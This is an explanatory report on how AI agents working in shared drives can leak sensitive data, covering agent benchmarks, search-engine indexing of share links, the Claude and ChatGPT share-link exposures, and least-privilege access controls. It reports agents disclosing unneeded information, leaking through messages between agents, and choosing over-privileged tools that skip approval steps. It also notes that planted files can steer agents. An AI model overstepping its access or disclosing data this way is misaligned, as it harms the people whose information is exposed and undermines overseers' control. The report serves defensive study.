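Telling the agent to avoid unneeded information helped more. A system prompt covering the types of overreach in the test reduced GPT-5.1's rate from 20.6% to 11.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.2% to 36.5%. The rate stayed above half its original level for all five models tested with this prompt.

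### Messages between agents

In some systems, a coordinator hands parts of a task to other agents. If one agent read the Northwind files and another wrote the summary, the first might pass on the entire salary spreadsheet, and the second would have to decide what to leave out.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, looked for this in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. They ran five models on each scenario, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, and counted a leak whenever protected information that the task didn't require appeared:

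| Where the information appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |

In 41.7% of the runs with two agents, the messages or memory contained information they shouldn't have but the final answer didn't, so checking only the final answers would have missed those cases. Dividing the work seems to have made the final answers safer, perhaps because the agent that writes the answer has less to do, but the information still spread inside the system.

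How much this matters depends on who can read the messages and the memory. If Ana's two agents worked only for her and nobody else could see their messages, the information would reach no new readers. It would if the agents kept their shared notes in a file in "For client", or if the same memory also served Dana, who can't open Northwind. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that unnecessary copies are a risk in themselves, because systems store them and infrastructure providers or attackers may be able to read them. That's reasonable, but the 68.8% mostly measures careless handling within a system and shouldn't be read as the chance that an outsider learns a secret.

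Somebody can steer an agent by planting a file in a shared folder for it to read. Half of the scenarios included an attack, but the attacks made almost no difference to how often messages leaked. Without an attack, messages still leaked in 69.3% of scenarios. In the same paper's separate tests of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. The paper attributes the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but the 69.3% figure rules that out. The rate probably depends a lot on how the researchers set up the agents and the tasks.

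AgentLeak can record the files that agents create, which would be the closest match to Ana's weekly summary, but its large-scale results don't cover them. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive information to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. Saving a summary also means sending text to a tool, so this is probably the most relevant figure in the paper, although it doesn't show who could have read what the agents sent.

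### What the simulations leave out

None of the three benchmarks puts the agent in a real folder with a real access control list. In CI-Work, the task description identifies the recipient. Ana's agent can only infer the recipient from the folder name, "For client", and a name like "Drafts" would have given it no clue. The benchmarks also don't include a folder that inherits an "anyone with the link" entry from the folder above, a group whose members the agent can't see, or a reader who arrives a month after the agent saves the file. In these respects, they're probably easier than real work.

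CI-Work's disclosure rates make agents look worse than they would in ordinary use, because every task in it contains sensitive information and most real tasks presumably don't. If a company's agents carried out 1,000 tasks a week, 2% of those tasks involved something the recipient shouldn't see, and the agents disclosed it in 27.8% of those cases, as GPT-5 did, there would be five or six disclosures a week, or about one in every 180 tasks. The 2% is a guess, and the figure might be much higher at a company that keeps its salaries in project folders.

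A more direct test would give an agent the same files and the same request twice, changing only who can open the destination folder. In one run, only Ana and Ben could read it, and in the other, anyone with the link could. The agent would have a tool for listing the folder's permissions but no instruction to use it. If it never checked them and wrote the salary into both summaries, that would be strong evidence that it had not considered the audience.

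## How public links end up in search engines

Carol can read the drafts in "For client" because Ana sent her the link. A stranger could open the folder too, but would need its address, which is a long string of characters. People who choose "anyone with the link" mostly rely on nobody being likely to guess that address. Once it appears somewhere a search engine crawls, though, strangers can find the folder by searching.

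### Four different states

People tend to call a file either private or public, but that hides some differences that matter here:

| State | Who can open the folder | How a stranger could come across it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Restricted | Only people on its access list | Finding it wouldn't help, because it won't open |
| Open to anyone with the link | Anyone who has the address | Somebody forwards or posts the address |
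| Findable by search | Anyone | The owner has allowed searches to return it |
| Indexed | Anyone, while the link still works | It's in a search engine's results |

Ana decides whether the folder is restricted, open to anyone with the link, or findable. A search engine may later index the folder even if she never made it findable.

Google calls the setting that makes a file findable "Public" and says that anyone can search for the file and open it without signing in. The choices depend on the type of account. Forcepoint's *Configuring Attributes for API scanning*, a guide for companies that use its security software, describes a "Searchable" menu with the options "Can find in search results" and "Must have link to access". This menu applies to searches within Drive by members of the same organisation.

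In Google's programming interface, this choice is a true-or-false field called allowFileDiscovery. Google defines it as whether the permission allows people to discover the file through search, and it applies only to entries for a domain or for "anyone". The entry on "For client" would look roughly like this:

`type: anyone, role: reader, allowFileDiscovery: false`

When the field is false, Drive doesn't show the folder to people who are searching. Carol can still post the address, though, and the setting doesn't guarantee that search engines will ignore it if she does. Google told Fox News that search engines may index a publicly shared document if someone posts its link where a crawler, a program that visits web pages and collects their links, can find it. Setting the field to true permits discovery but doesn't guarantee a listing.

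The field is also easy to miss because Drive returns only the kind, ID, type and role of each permission on a file unless a program requests other fields. An agent that lists the permissions on "For client" with the default request would see "anyone, reader" whether or not Ana had made the folder findable.

Ana also cannot set an end date on the link. Drive accepts expiry times only for named users and groups, so if she wants the folder open until the project finishes in June, she has to remember to close it then. Stanford University IT's *Is Your Google Drive Sharing More Than You Realize?* calls this the "set and forget" problem, in which people make a file public for a temporary need and never switch it back.

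### From a link to a search result

Suppose Carol wants a freelance designer to look at the drafts and pastes the folder's address into a public forum.

1. Ana has already turned on link sharing, so the address works for anyone. No search engine has come across it yet.
2. Carol posts the address on a forum page that anyone can read.
3. A search engine's crawler visits the forum, finds the link and adds it to the list of addresses to visit.
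4. Before visiting, the crawler checks a file called robots.txt on the website that hosts the folder. Website owners use this file to list the parts of a site that crawlers should stay out of.
5. If robots.txt allows the visit, the crawler opens the page, and the search engine can store the text and list it. If robots.txt forbids the visit, the crawler doesn't open the page.

Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* explains that a page the crawler never opened can still appear in search results. Google may list the page's address if other sites link to it, along with public information such as the wording of those links. If Carol's link read "Northwind draft budget", a search for those words might bring up Ana's folder even though Google had never opened it.

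Ana took no part in this after she turned on the link. She may have chosen Carol carefully, but it was Carol who decided to post the link on the forum.

### Why robots.txt and noindex don't work together

Website owners have a separate way to keep a page out of search results, an instruction called noindex. It goes in the page's code or in a header, a line of technical information that the server sends with the page. Adding a robots.txt block as an extra precaution is a mistake.

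The crawler has to open a page to read the noindex instruction. If robots.txt keeps the crawler out, it never reads the instruction, and Google treats the page as though the instruction weren't there:

| Does robots.txt block the page? | Does the page have noindex? | What Google can do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No | No | Read the page and list it with a description |
| No | Yes | Read the instruction and leave the page out |
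| Yes | No | List the bare address if other sites link to it |
| Yes | Yes | List the bare address if other sites link to it |

The bottom two rows are the same, so noindex has no effect on a page that robots.txt blocks. An owner who wants to use noindex to keep a page out of Google has to let Google's crawler read it. Google also points out that robots.txt can't force crawlers to obey, and that other search engines' crawlers might ignore it. It recommends password protection for anything that needs to stay secure.

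Bare addresses in search results may not be much cause for concern. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Indexes Blocked Web Pages*, John Mueller of Google says that when Google can't crawl a page, there isn't much to index. Someone might find the page with a "site:" search, which limits results to one website, but Mueller says the average user won't see it and adds, "I wouldn't fuss over it."

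Mueller's advice is sensible for the junk addresses he was asked about, which bots had created, but it doesn't apply to private material. Anyone can type a "site:" search in a few seconds to look for bare addresses. A person who clicks on one gets the whole page, because robots.txt applies only to crawlers.

### Shared Claude chats, July 2026

On 25 July 2026, a Reddit user typed `site:claude.ai/share` into Google and got a long list of other people's conversations with Claude. When a Claude user presses "share", Claude saves a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address, which the user can send to anyone. Nolan (2026) notes in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that the link doesn't give access to the rest of the account. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns clients in *Think before you link* (2026) that a link can include all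 the earlier messages as well as the one the user wanted to share.

Mishcon de Reya reports more than 200 listed conversations, across at least 25 pages of results, and says nobody knows how many people were affected. Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo had listed them too. 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* brought the story to a wider audience on 27 July. The material reportedly included cryptocurrency wallet keys, medical information, and the names and phone numbers of primary school children.

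Artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make in Claude, also appeared in search results. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* describes business plans and a document on how to run a clinical trial, though Axios couldn't verify who had made them or whether their contents were genuine. According to a report by the news site Decrypt, which SoylentNews' *Your Shared Claude Chats Were Being Quietly Published on Google* reproduces at length, a search for artifacts found payroll spreadsheets with employees' names.

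#### What the checks on 27 July found

A writer at Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* examined the technical settings of Claude's share pages on 27 July and found that:

- Claude's robots.txt file told all crawlers, including Google's, to stay out of the share pages.
- A live share page came with a header that Google treats as equivalent to noindex.
- The same header came back when the writer's request claimed to be from Google's crawler.
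- The robots.txt file didn't mention the address path for artifacts.

So the share pages were in the bottom row of the table above. Daniel J. Glover, an independent IT consultant, had reported the same conflict a day earlier.

The checks couldn't show whether the header was there before the weekend, or what Google's crawler received when it first found the addresses. A request that only claims to come from Google may also get a different reply than the real crawler does. The writer didn't check whether individual artifacts had a noindex instruction, so the checks provide little evidence about why Google listed them.

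Decrypt gives a different account, in which Anthropic had left out noindex, then added it, and Google began removing the results by 26 July. The dates may be right. But Decrypt also reports that robots.txt was already blocking the share pages. If so, Google couldn't have read a noindex instruction, so including one would have made no difference, and adding it later doesn't explain why the results disappeared. I think it's likelier that Anthropic asked Google to remove them, though this is a guess, since Google told Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026) that site owners can quickly get addresses removed from its results.

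The artifacts stayed listed after the conversations had gone. Axios could still find them on the afternoon of 27 July, by which time the conversations no longer appeared, and Mishcon de Reya reported on 19 August that a search for them still returned a list.

#### What users saw before they shared

*A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online* (Dupré, 2026) reports that after a user pressed "share", Claude showed a notice describing the result as public. The sharing option was labeled "Anyone with a link". According to Protos' *Search engines fix Claude leak but Perplexity users’ files still online*, nothing warned users that search engines might list what they shared.

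"Public" suggests that anybody might see the conversation, while "anyone with a link" sounds like it means the people the user is about to send it to. Someone in a hurry to show a colleague a chat would probably assume the second meaning.

#### Anthropic's position and the reply to it

Anthropic said that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats and that the links "are not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It told the news site TechCrunch that search engines will index only links posted where crawlers can reach them, not links sent in private messages. Google agreed that people may have posted the links on social media or forums.

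Anthropic is probably right about how the addresses got out. If search engines had obtained a full list of shared chats, they would presumably have shown far more than a few hundred, given how many people use Claude. Nobody has published evidence of another route.

Critics mostly focus on what users could reasonably have expected. Mishcon de Reya argues that people may take "anyone with a link" to mean that only those who receive the link can read the conversation, and recommends separate options for sharing a link privately and publishing to the web. Search Engine Journal points out that Anthropic's statement doesn't address the conflict between robots.txt and the header. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, summarises Anthropic's position as "it's not their problem".

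One fact in the critics' favour is that the person who posts a link may not be the person who created it. If a user sends a chat to one colleague, who then posts it on a forum, the user chose to share it with the colleague, but it's hard to argue that they chose the forum post too.

This had also happened before. In September 2025, Forbes found hundreds of shared Claude conversations in Google. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reports that Anthropic said then, too, that users had posted the links, and added that it blocked search engines from crawling its site. According to Google, blocking crawlers doesn't keep an address out of the results, and it stops noindex, the instruction to leave a page out, from working. Anthropic was still blocking crawlers ten months later.

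### ChatGPT, August 2025

The earlier ChatGPT case was much larger. At the end of July 2025, Fast Company reported that thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google. *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) then described a researcher's collection of almost 100,000 of them, including discussions of confidential contracts and what appeared to be the text of non-disclosure agreements.

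ChatGPT used to let users make a shared conversation discoverable through search engines by turning on an option, which had the same effect as Drive's "Public" setting. OpenAI's security chief said the company had removed the option, and OpenAI also had the shared chats taken out of search results.

These users had formally agreed to much more than Claude's users had. Yet many of the conversations are so personal or confidential that it's hard to believe everyone understood what they were agreeing to. A clearly labelled choice probably helps less than its designers hope, especially when someone sees it while sending a link to a friend.

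Even with the option removed, whether a ChatGPT link posted on a forum appears in search results depends on how OpenAI has set up robots.txt and noindex. The same was true for Anthropic and its links.

Other companies have made similar mistakes. On the day search engines removed the Claude conversations, Protos could still open dozens of files that customers made with Perplexity's Computer product by searching for the standard form of its share addresses. Perplexity's sharing menu described these files as visible to "anyone with the link".

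### Documents

Exposed chats get most of the attention, but people have exposed documents in the same way, and documents are most of what an agent produces in a shared drive.

A contractor for Pageloot, a company that makes QR codes, needed the login details for the company's staging environment, a test version of its system. To have them on several devices, the contractor put them in a Google Doc and opened it to anyone with the link. Later, while working on something else, a Pageloot developer typed the company's domain into Google, and the search box suggested the address of a staging server followed by what looked like a password.

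Fox News reports that Google had indexed the document, citing an interview that Pageloot co-founder Siim Kostabi gave to The Register. Nobody has explained how Google found the document's address. The suggestion apparently contained text from inside the document, so it exposed more than the address alone would have. This account comes only from the company that made the mistake, though companies rarely invent stories like this about themselves.

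Pageloot was lucky that the person who saw the suggestion worked there. Otherwise, the password could have stayed exposed indefinitely, as Malwarebytes points out in *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026).

Ateam, a Japanese game developer, had files in Google Drive open to anyone with the link from March 2017 until November 2023, according to a report carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre. The 1,369 files contained personal information on 935,779 people. About 99% of them were customers, and the rest included business partners, employees and job applicants.

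TechRadar's *This company made a significant Google Drive security error* quotes Ateam's statement that the files were open to "anyone who knew the exact URL link". Ateam found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and neither report mentions a search engine indexing the files. So a stranger could have read the data of the 935,779 people, but it's possible that none did. Ateam discovered the problem only because a security product it was trying out flagged the files.

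Malwarebytes cites a scan of about 6.5 million Google Drive files by the security company Metomic, which found that 0.5%, or roughly 32,500 files, were fully public. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, left 85 Google Docs open for anyone with the link to edit, and later stopped its users from sharing company documents publicly.

It can be impossible to work out afterwards how something got into a search engine. In August 2026, the solo developer of the game *Operation Octo* said that Google's AI had given a player the name of an unannounced character, "Vantage Tripod", which existed only in a private Google Doc. TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* (2026) explains that nobody could reproduce the original answer, because after the developer complained on Reddit, Google's AI cited that complaint when it gave the name. Google says it doesn't train its main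 AI models on private documents. The case isn't good evidence that it does, or of how the AI got the name, but it shows that a public complaint can quickly make such an answer impossible to investigate.

### When the folder's link is already out

Suppose Carol posted the link to the "For client" folder in March. Every Friday after that, Ana's agent saves a new summary there, and each one inherits the folder's link setting. By the end of the year, the agent has added about 40 summaries. Someone who found the folder in March can go back and read them all, even if no search engine has listed the summaries.

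A leaked folder link is worse than a leaked link to a Claude chat, at least when an agent adds files to the folder every week and nobody checks who has the link. A shared chat is a snapshot that leaves out anything the user types afterwards, but a folder link also exposes files added later.

The chance that somebody posts the address also grows with the number of people who have it. If each of them has a 1% chance of posting it somewhere public in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

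$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

That comes to about 5% with 5 people, 18% with 20, and 40% with 50. The 1% is invented, and Ana can't know *n* either, because link sharing doesn't record who has received the address.

An agent can't tell from a file's permissions whether its public link has been posted on a forum. It can read "anyone" in the permission entry and, if it requests allowFileDiscovery, the value "false", but neither shows where the link has been shared. Search Engine Journal advises treating a public share link as a public web page from the moment it exists. That seems excessive for a person sending lunch plans to a friend, but it's the right assumption for an agent about to save a summary of the Northwind budget, because the agent can't check whether the link has stayed private.

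An agent may also be the one that posts the link. Asked to tell the client's developers that the drafts are ready, it might paste the address of "For client" into a project discussion that happens to be public. The agents in the PixelLeak case did something similar when they put screenshots in public repositories for reviewers to see.

Public links may also expose Ana's own details. Google says that anyone who opens a file through its link can see the owner's name and email address. If the agent signs in as Ana, she owns the summaries, so a stranger who finds one could contact her about it or send her a convincing fake email.

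### Closing a link and clearing a search result

If Ana finds "For client" in Google's results, she has two separate problems. The link still works, and the search engine still lists it. Fixing one doesn't fix the other:

| | The link still works | Ana has closed the link |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Listed in search results** | Strangers can find the folder and read it | Strangers may still see the address or some stored text, but can't open the folder |
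| **Not listed** | Anyone who already has the address can read it | Only people on the access list can read it |

On 27 July, many of the Claude conversations were in the bottom left of this table. Nolan found that the search that had revealed them no longer worked, but many of the links still opened for anyone who had them. Thousands of people had seen the Reddit thread by then, and some had presumably kept the links.

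Users could close the links themselves in Claude's privacy settings. Closing a link doesn't remove its address from Google, and Search Engine Journal says users can't request removal because Anthropic controls the site. Unsharing a chat also doesn't unpublish an artifact the user made in it, so the user has to unpublish the artifact separately. Google Drive likewise separates publishing a document to the web from sharing it. If Ana had also published a draft, she would have to stop publishing it as well as close the link.

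Ana should close the link first, since that stops new readers even if search engines still list the page. If she needs to find out who was affected, Mishcon de Reya advises saving the addresses, screenshots and any logs before asking for anything to be removed. She would then have to check each search engine, because a page that has gone from Google can still appear in Bing. A "site:" search that finds nothing is only weak reassurance, because Mueller has said these searches aren't meant to be complete.

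None of this recovers copies that people have already made. Somebody had saved 453 of the Claude conversations to a public GitHub repository, along with 519 from xAI's chatbot Grok, for a total of 11,241 messages. Pageloot was able to make its leaked passwords useless by changing them, but Ana can't do the same with the new analyst's salary.

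## Limiting what the agent can reach

The agent can't put a salary in a client summary if it has never read the salary. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with only the rights the job requires. For Ana's weekly summary, the agent needs only to read the meeting notes, the schedule and the budget, and to save one new document a week. An editor role on "Northwind project" allows far more, and Ana, Ben and their administrator have several ways to restrict that access.

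### Choosing files one at a time

The narrowest Google Drive scope is drive.file, which covers only the files a person uses with an app. Google says drive.readonly lets an app see and download all of a user's Drive files.

People usually choose files for the app in the Google Picker, a window that shows their Drive. In *drive.file scope* (Wells, 2019), Eric Koleda of Google explains that the app gets access as soon as the user clicks "Select". It also gets access to files it creates and files the user opens with it from Drive's own menu. Knowing a file's ID does not give the app access.

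The Picker can also offer folders, but according to Koleda, picking a folder gives no access to the files inside. If Ana picked "Northwind project", the agent would not get its contents. *Selecting a folder in the Google Picker with the drive.file scope* describes the same behavior and argues that it must be a fault, since the user was clearly trying to share the contents. The suggested workaround was to use the scope for the entire Drive. Google has no scope that covers only one folder and its contents.

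Picking a folder does help when the agent needs to write files. Google (2013) recommended letting users pick the folder where an app saves its files, because the app then needs only drive.file. Ana could pick the notes, the schedule and the budget, then pick "For client" as the destination. The agent could write its summary there but could not reach Ben's spreadsheet, even though Ana can open it and the agent signs in as her. The agent also could not reach any other file that someone adds to Northwind later.

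With this scope, Ana has to pick each week's notes before the agent can use them. The agent can't search the folder for something she has forgotten, and that kind of search is a large part of why people want an agent. Steven Bazyl also explained in the same thread that Google ties the authorisation to the app, so each new token covers every file picked so far. The scope works by file, so the agent would still see the salaries if Ben typed them into a new tab of the budget.

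Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request the broad Drive scopes if their apps handle only specific files. Yet Google's own connector for AI agents requests both drive.readonly and drive.file, according to Google's set-up instructions. The connector is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications to tools. By the wording of the two scopes, an agent signed in as Ana could read everything in her Drive but change only the files it had created or she had used with it. It could therefore read Ben's figures but not change them.

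Ben can block this connector by restricting the spreadsheet itself. According to Google's *Drive MCP file eligibility*, agents using the server can't open a file with controls that prevent downloading, copying or printing. Ben would need to apply those controls to editors as well as viewers, because Ana is an editor. Google has let owners do this since July 2025. The server checks each file in a folder separately. It would omit the spreadsheet from the agent's search results without notice, and return an error if the agent requested it directly.

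Blocking downloads and copying is easier than moving the file into a limited-access folder, but Ana could no longer copy figures from the spreadsheet into the budget. The eligibility rules are also specific to Google's server, so a different connector might still read the contents, though the download block could stop some other connectors too.

### Microsoft's Selected scopes

Microsoft's Selected scopes can also limit a grant to one file, and unlike drive.file, they can cover a folder and its contents. Even with the scope, the app has no access until someone gives it a role on an item, and the choice of item determines how far that access reaches.

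Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* shows how to give an app a role on a "Critical Info" folder. The role covered every file in the folder, as in Michev's test, but the app couldn't see the library's other folders or the site's other libraries because SharePoint left them out of its replies.

A role on Northwind would therefore keep Ana's agent out of other projects but not out of Ben's spreadsheet. Giving the agent separate roles on the notes, the schedule and the budget would keep it out of the spreadsheet.

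Individual grants take more work than picking files in Google Drive. The walk-through uses a script, an account with the SharePoint administrator role, and internal identifiers for the library and the folder. Ana probably couldn't do this herself and would have to ask an administrator whenever there were new notes. Each grant also breaks permission inheritance on the file, which causes side effects that SharePoint users already complain about.

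SharePoint offers apps four roles: read, write, owner and fullcontrol. With the matching scope, an app that has the owner or fullcontrol role on a site or library can manage permissions on the files inside, so an agent with either role might widen its own access. The write role includes reading, so SharePoint can't let an agent add a summary to a folder without also letting it read the folder.

An administrator can end the agent's access by deleting its role on an item or by revoking the scope everywhere. But an app may hold several Selected scopes. If it has one for sites and another for lists, revoking the sites scope doesn't affect its access to a list through the lists scope.

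### A folder of the agent's own

Ana could remove the agent's access to Northwind and give it two new folders instead. It would have viewer access to "Agent reads" and editor access to "Agent writes". People would copy the files the agent needs into "Agent reads", and Ana would move finished summaries from "Agent writes" to "For client".

Permission inheritance works the same way in these folders as it does in Northwind. But Ben saved his spreadsheet in Northwind because the related budget was there, without thinking about the agent. He is much less likely to put it in a folder called "Agent reads" unless he wants the agent to read it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of arrangement, which they called "fail-safe defaults", where a system refuses access unless somebody has given permission. If people forget to use the agent's folder, the agent sees too little, and somebody will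 notice that the summary is missing something.

Copies go out of date, so someone has to replace them. If the summary needs new copies of three files each week and each takes a minute, that's 156 minutes a year, though the interruption is probably a bigger problem than the time. Ana can't avoid the copying by using shortcuts, at least with Google's server, because the server separately checks permission for the file a shortcut points to. A shortcut to the budget doesn't help if the agent can't open the budget itself.

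Moving the live budget into "Agent reads" would solve the problem of old copies, but Ben would again have a reason to save the salaries there, next to the budget.

Ana could also leave the agent in Northwind and stop a subfolder for sensitive files from inheriting permissions. This suits a team that knows what it needs to protect and always keeps it in the same place. It takes almost no work from week to week, but anything people forget to put in the subfolder stays open to the agent. A payroll team would probably remember to use it, but Ben might not have thought of it, since he needed the salaries only for an afternoon's work on staff costs.

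Both arrangements depend on the agent having its own identity. If it signs in as Ana with a scope for her whole Drive, it can read Northwind whether or not she has made it a separate folder. It can also read a limited subfolder if Ben has added Ana to it.

### Separating reading from writing

The disclosure in the Northwind example requires an agent to read something and write somewhere else, so taking away either ability would prevent it. Notion makes this simple by letting a connection insert content without being able to read it. An insert-only connection on the Northwind page could create new pages but couldn't read the salary page or change existing ones. Notion recommends this for connections that only bring data in, such as one that files a new page whenever a customer fills in a form.

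The agent has to read pages to write a weekly summary, so insert-only access alone would be too narrow. Ana could give it two connections, with a read-only one attached to the notes, the schedule and the budget, and an insert-only one attached to the client's page. The agent couldn't read Ben's salaries as long as they were on a separate page that wasn't nested under any of the three pages it can read.

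If Ana attached the read-only connection to the whole Northwind page instead, the agent could read the salaries but couldn't write them into Notion. It might still mention them in its reply to Ana, which is harmless because she can already open the page. But if the agent could also send email or post in a team chat, it could expose the salaries there, since Notion's capabilities control only what it does in Notion.

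Notion also treats reading comments and reading pages as separate permissions, and a connection can be set up without access to users' names and email addresses. An agent that summarises a schedule, for example, doesn't need the addresses.

### Hiding or closing a whole site

Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that removes a SharePoint site's files from organisation-wide search and Copilot's chat answers without changing who can open them. An administrator switches it on for each site, or lets the people who run the sites do so if they give a reason. The organisation needs a Copilot licence and Microsoft's advanced SharePoint management tools.

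The setting originally exempted files that a user owned or had recently used. This would have made the setting nearly useless for a folder like Northwind, where the people who might reveal the salaries use the files every week. If Ana had opened Ben's spreadsheet on Monday, Copilot could have drawn on it for her on Tuesday.

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove the exception for recently viewed, edited or shared files by the end of the month. It also said it would remove the Copilot button and similar features from the restricted sites. Microsoft doesn't separately mention files that a user owns, but it says content from these sites will no longer appear in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search, which suggests that those files will be excluded too.

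Anyone with permission can still open the files, and searches made inside the site still work. The setting applies only to Microsoft's own search and Copilot, so another company's agent with a role on Northwind could still read the spreadsheet. It also covers the whole site. If Northwind were one folder in a site for all the company's projects, using the setting to protect one spreadsheet would hide every project from Copilot.

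Microsoft warns that using the setting too widely makes search and Copilot less accurate, and that a site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to update. Microsoft presents the setting as a temporary measure while an organisation fixes its permissions, and that seems the best use for it.

Restricted Access Control, a different SharePoint setting with a similar name, does affect who can open the files. It limits a site to members of chosen groups, and people outside those groups lose access even to files shared with them directly. If the company limited the Northwind site to the project team, Copilot couldn't show the salaries to Dana because she wouldn't have access to them. Ana is on the team, so Copilot could still use them in its answers to her.

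Google's controls for administrators are coarser still. According to Google, agents in an organisation's Google Workspace can request access to all its Google data by default. An administrator can block an agent from Google data or allow only certain scopes. If the administrator allowed drive.file but not the broader Drive scopes, Ana couldn't give the agent access to her whole Drive, even by accident, but she also couldn't use agents that need to search it.

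Whether Ben's spreadsheet stays out of reach often depends on whose permissions the agent uses:

| Measure | Agent with its own identity | Agent signed in as Ana |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ana picks three files under drive.file | Rarely applies, because a person picks the files | Out of reach |
| Ben blocks downloading, copying and printing | Out of reach through Google's server | Out of reach through Google's server |
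| Selected scope, with a role on the whole folder | Can read it | Can read it |
| Selected scope, with roles on three files | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Separate folders for the agent | Out of reach unless someone puts it there | Can read it under a broad scope |
| Limited subfolder that Ana can open | Out of reach | Can read it under a broad scope |
| Insert-only access to the Notion page | Out of reach | Out of reach if her personal token has the same limit |
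| Restricted Content Discovery | Can read it | Copilot can't find it, but other agents can |

### Why it's hard to know what an agent will need

Picking files or filling a special folder works when Ana knows in advance what the agent will need. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why she often won't. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and other people can check the code to see if the list is reasonable. An agent has no fixed set of tasks, so the permissions it should have depend on requests the user hasn't made yet.

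In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, to say that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent has to read it. The safest approach would be to clear the agent's memory of the conversation and work out new permissions from the new request, but the agent would lose what it had learnt. If it keeps that memory, text that strangers wrote on the issue page may influence the decision about what it can do next.

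An agent may also discover partway through a task that it needs to read more. While summarising issue 745, it may find that the issue depends on another and reasonably decide to read both. In Northwind, Ana might ask why the project is over budget, and the agent might learn from the meeting notes that the answer is in Ben's spreadsheet. Reading the spreadsheet would then be part of the job, but including individual salaries in a summary for Carol still wouldn't be.

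*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that access rules written by hand soon become inadequate as an agent's plans change. In its design, a permanent agent holds the user's information. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that disappears when the task ends. A filter passes on only what it judges the task to need, and may ask the user to justify anything extra. This would suit Ana well if the filter worked correctly, but the filter learns its rules from how earlier tasks went, so it could make mistakes about a spreadsheet that nobody has labelled as sensitive.

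Users don't reliably judge whether an agent needs the access it requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. An agent that starts with narrow permissions but often asks to extend them can therefore end up with nearly as much access as one given broad permissions.

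### Six of 11 agents

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more power than they needed in over 30% of cases. Its test, ToolPrivBench, has 544 invented scenarios. In each one, the agent gets a task and six tools. Three are ordinary, and three have greater powers, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a high-privilege one.

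The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a case against it if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. These are the six models that did so in over 30% of cases:

| Model | Share of cases |
| :- | -: |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | about 43% |
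| Grok 4.1 Fast | about 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |

The two approximate figures follow from the paper's results for each type of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 2.6%, and GPT-5.2 had a rate of 9.7%.

Without the errors, the numbers would be much lower. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but it turned to one 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two. So the finding is mostly about what agents do when something goes wrong, which the headline figure alone doesn't show. Agents do meet temporary errors in real work, though presumably not on the first use of every ordinary tool.

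The count of six may not be stable either. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on four of the six models and got 56.6% for Qwen3-8B and 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B, but only 18.6% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. They ordered the tools differently and may have used different model settings, so an exact match was unlikely, but Llama-3.1-8B's drop from 55.9% to 12.9% is large. Several of these models are also small or old by late-2026 standards.

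One of the benchmark's five types of risk is opening more data than the task requires, which is close to Ana's problem. An agent that gets an error when it requests the meeting notes might search all of Ana's Drive. In scenarios of this type, the rate was 44.4% for MiniMax-M2.7, 31.3% for Qwen3.5-397B and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of unnecessarily powerful tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since a harmless request, such as updating a calendar or finding some notes, gives the model no reason to refuse. Training aimed directly at choosing weaker tools worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

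### Elastic least privilege

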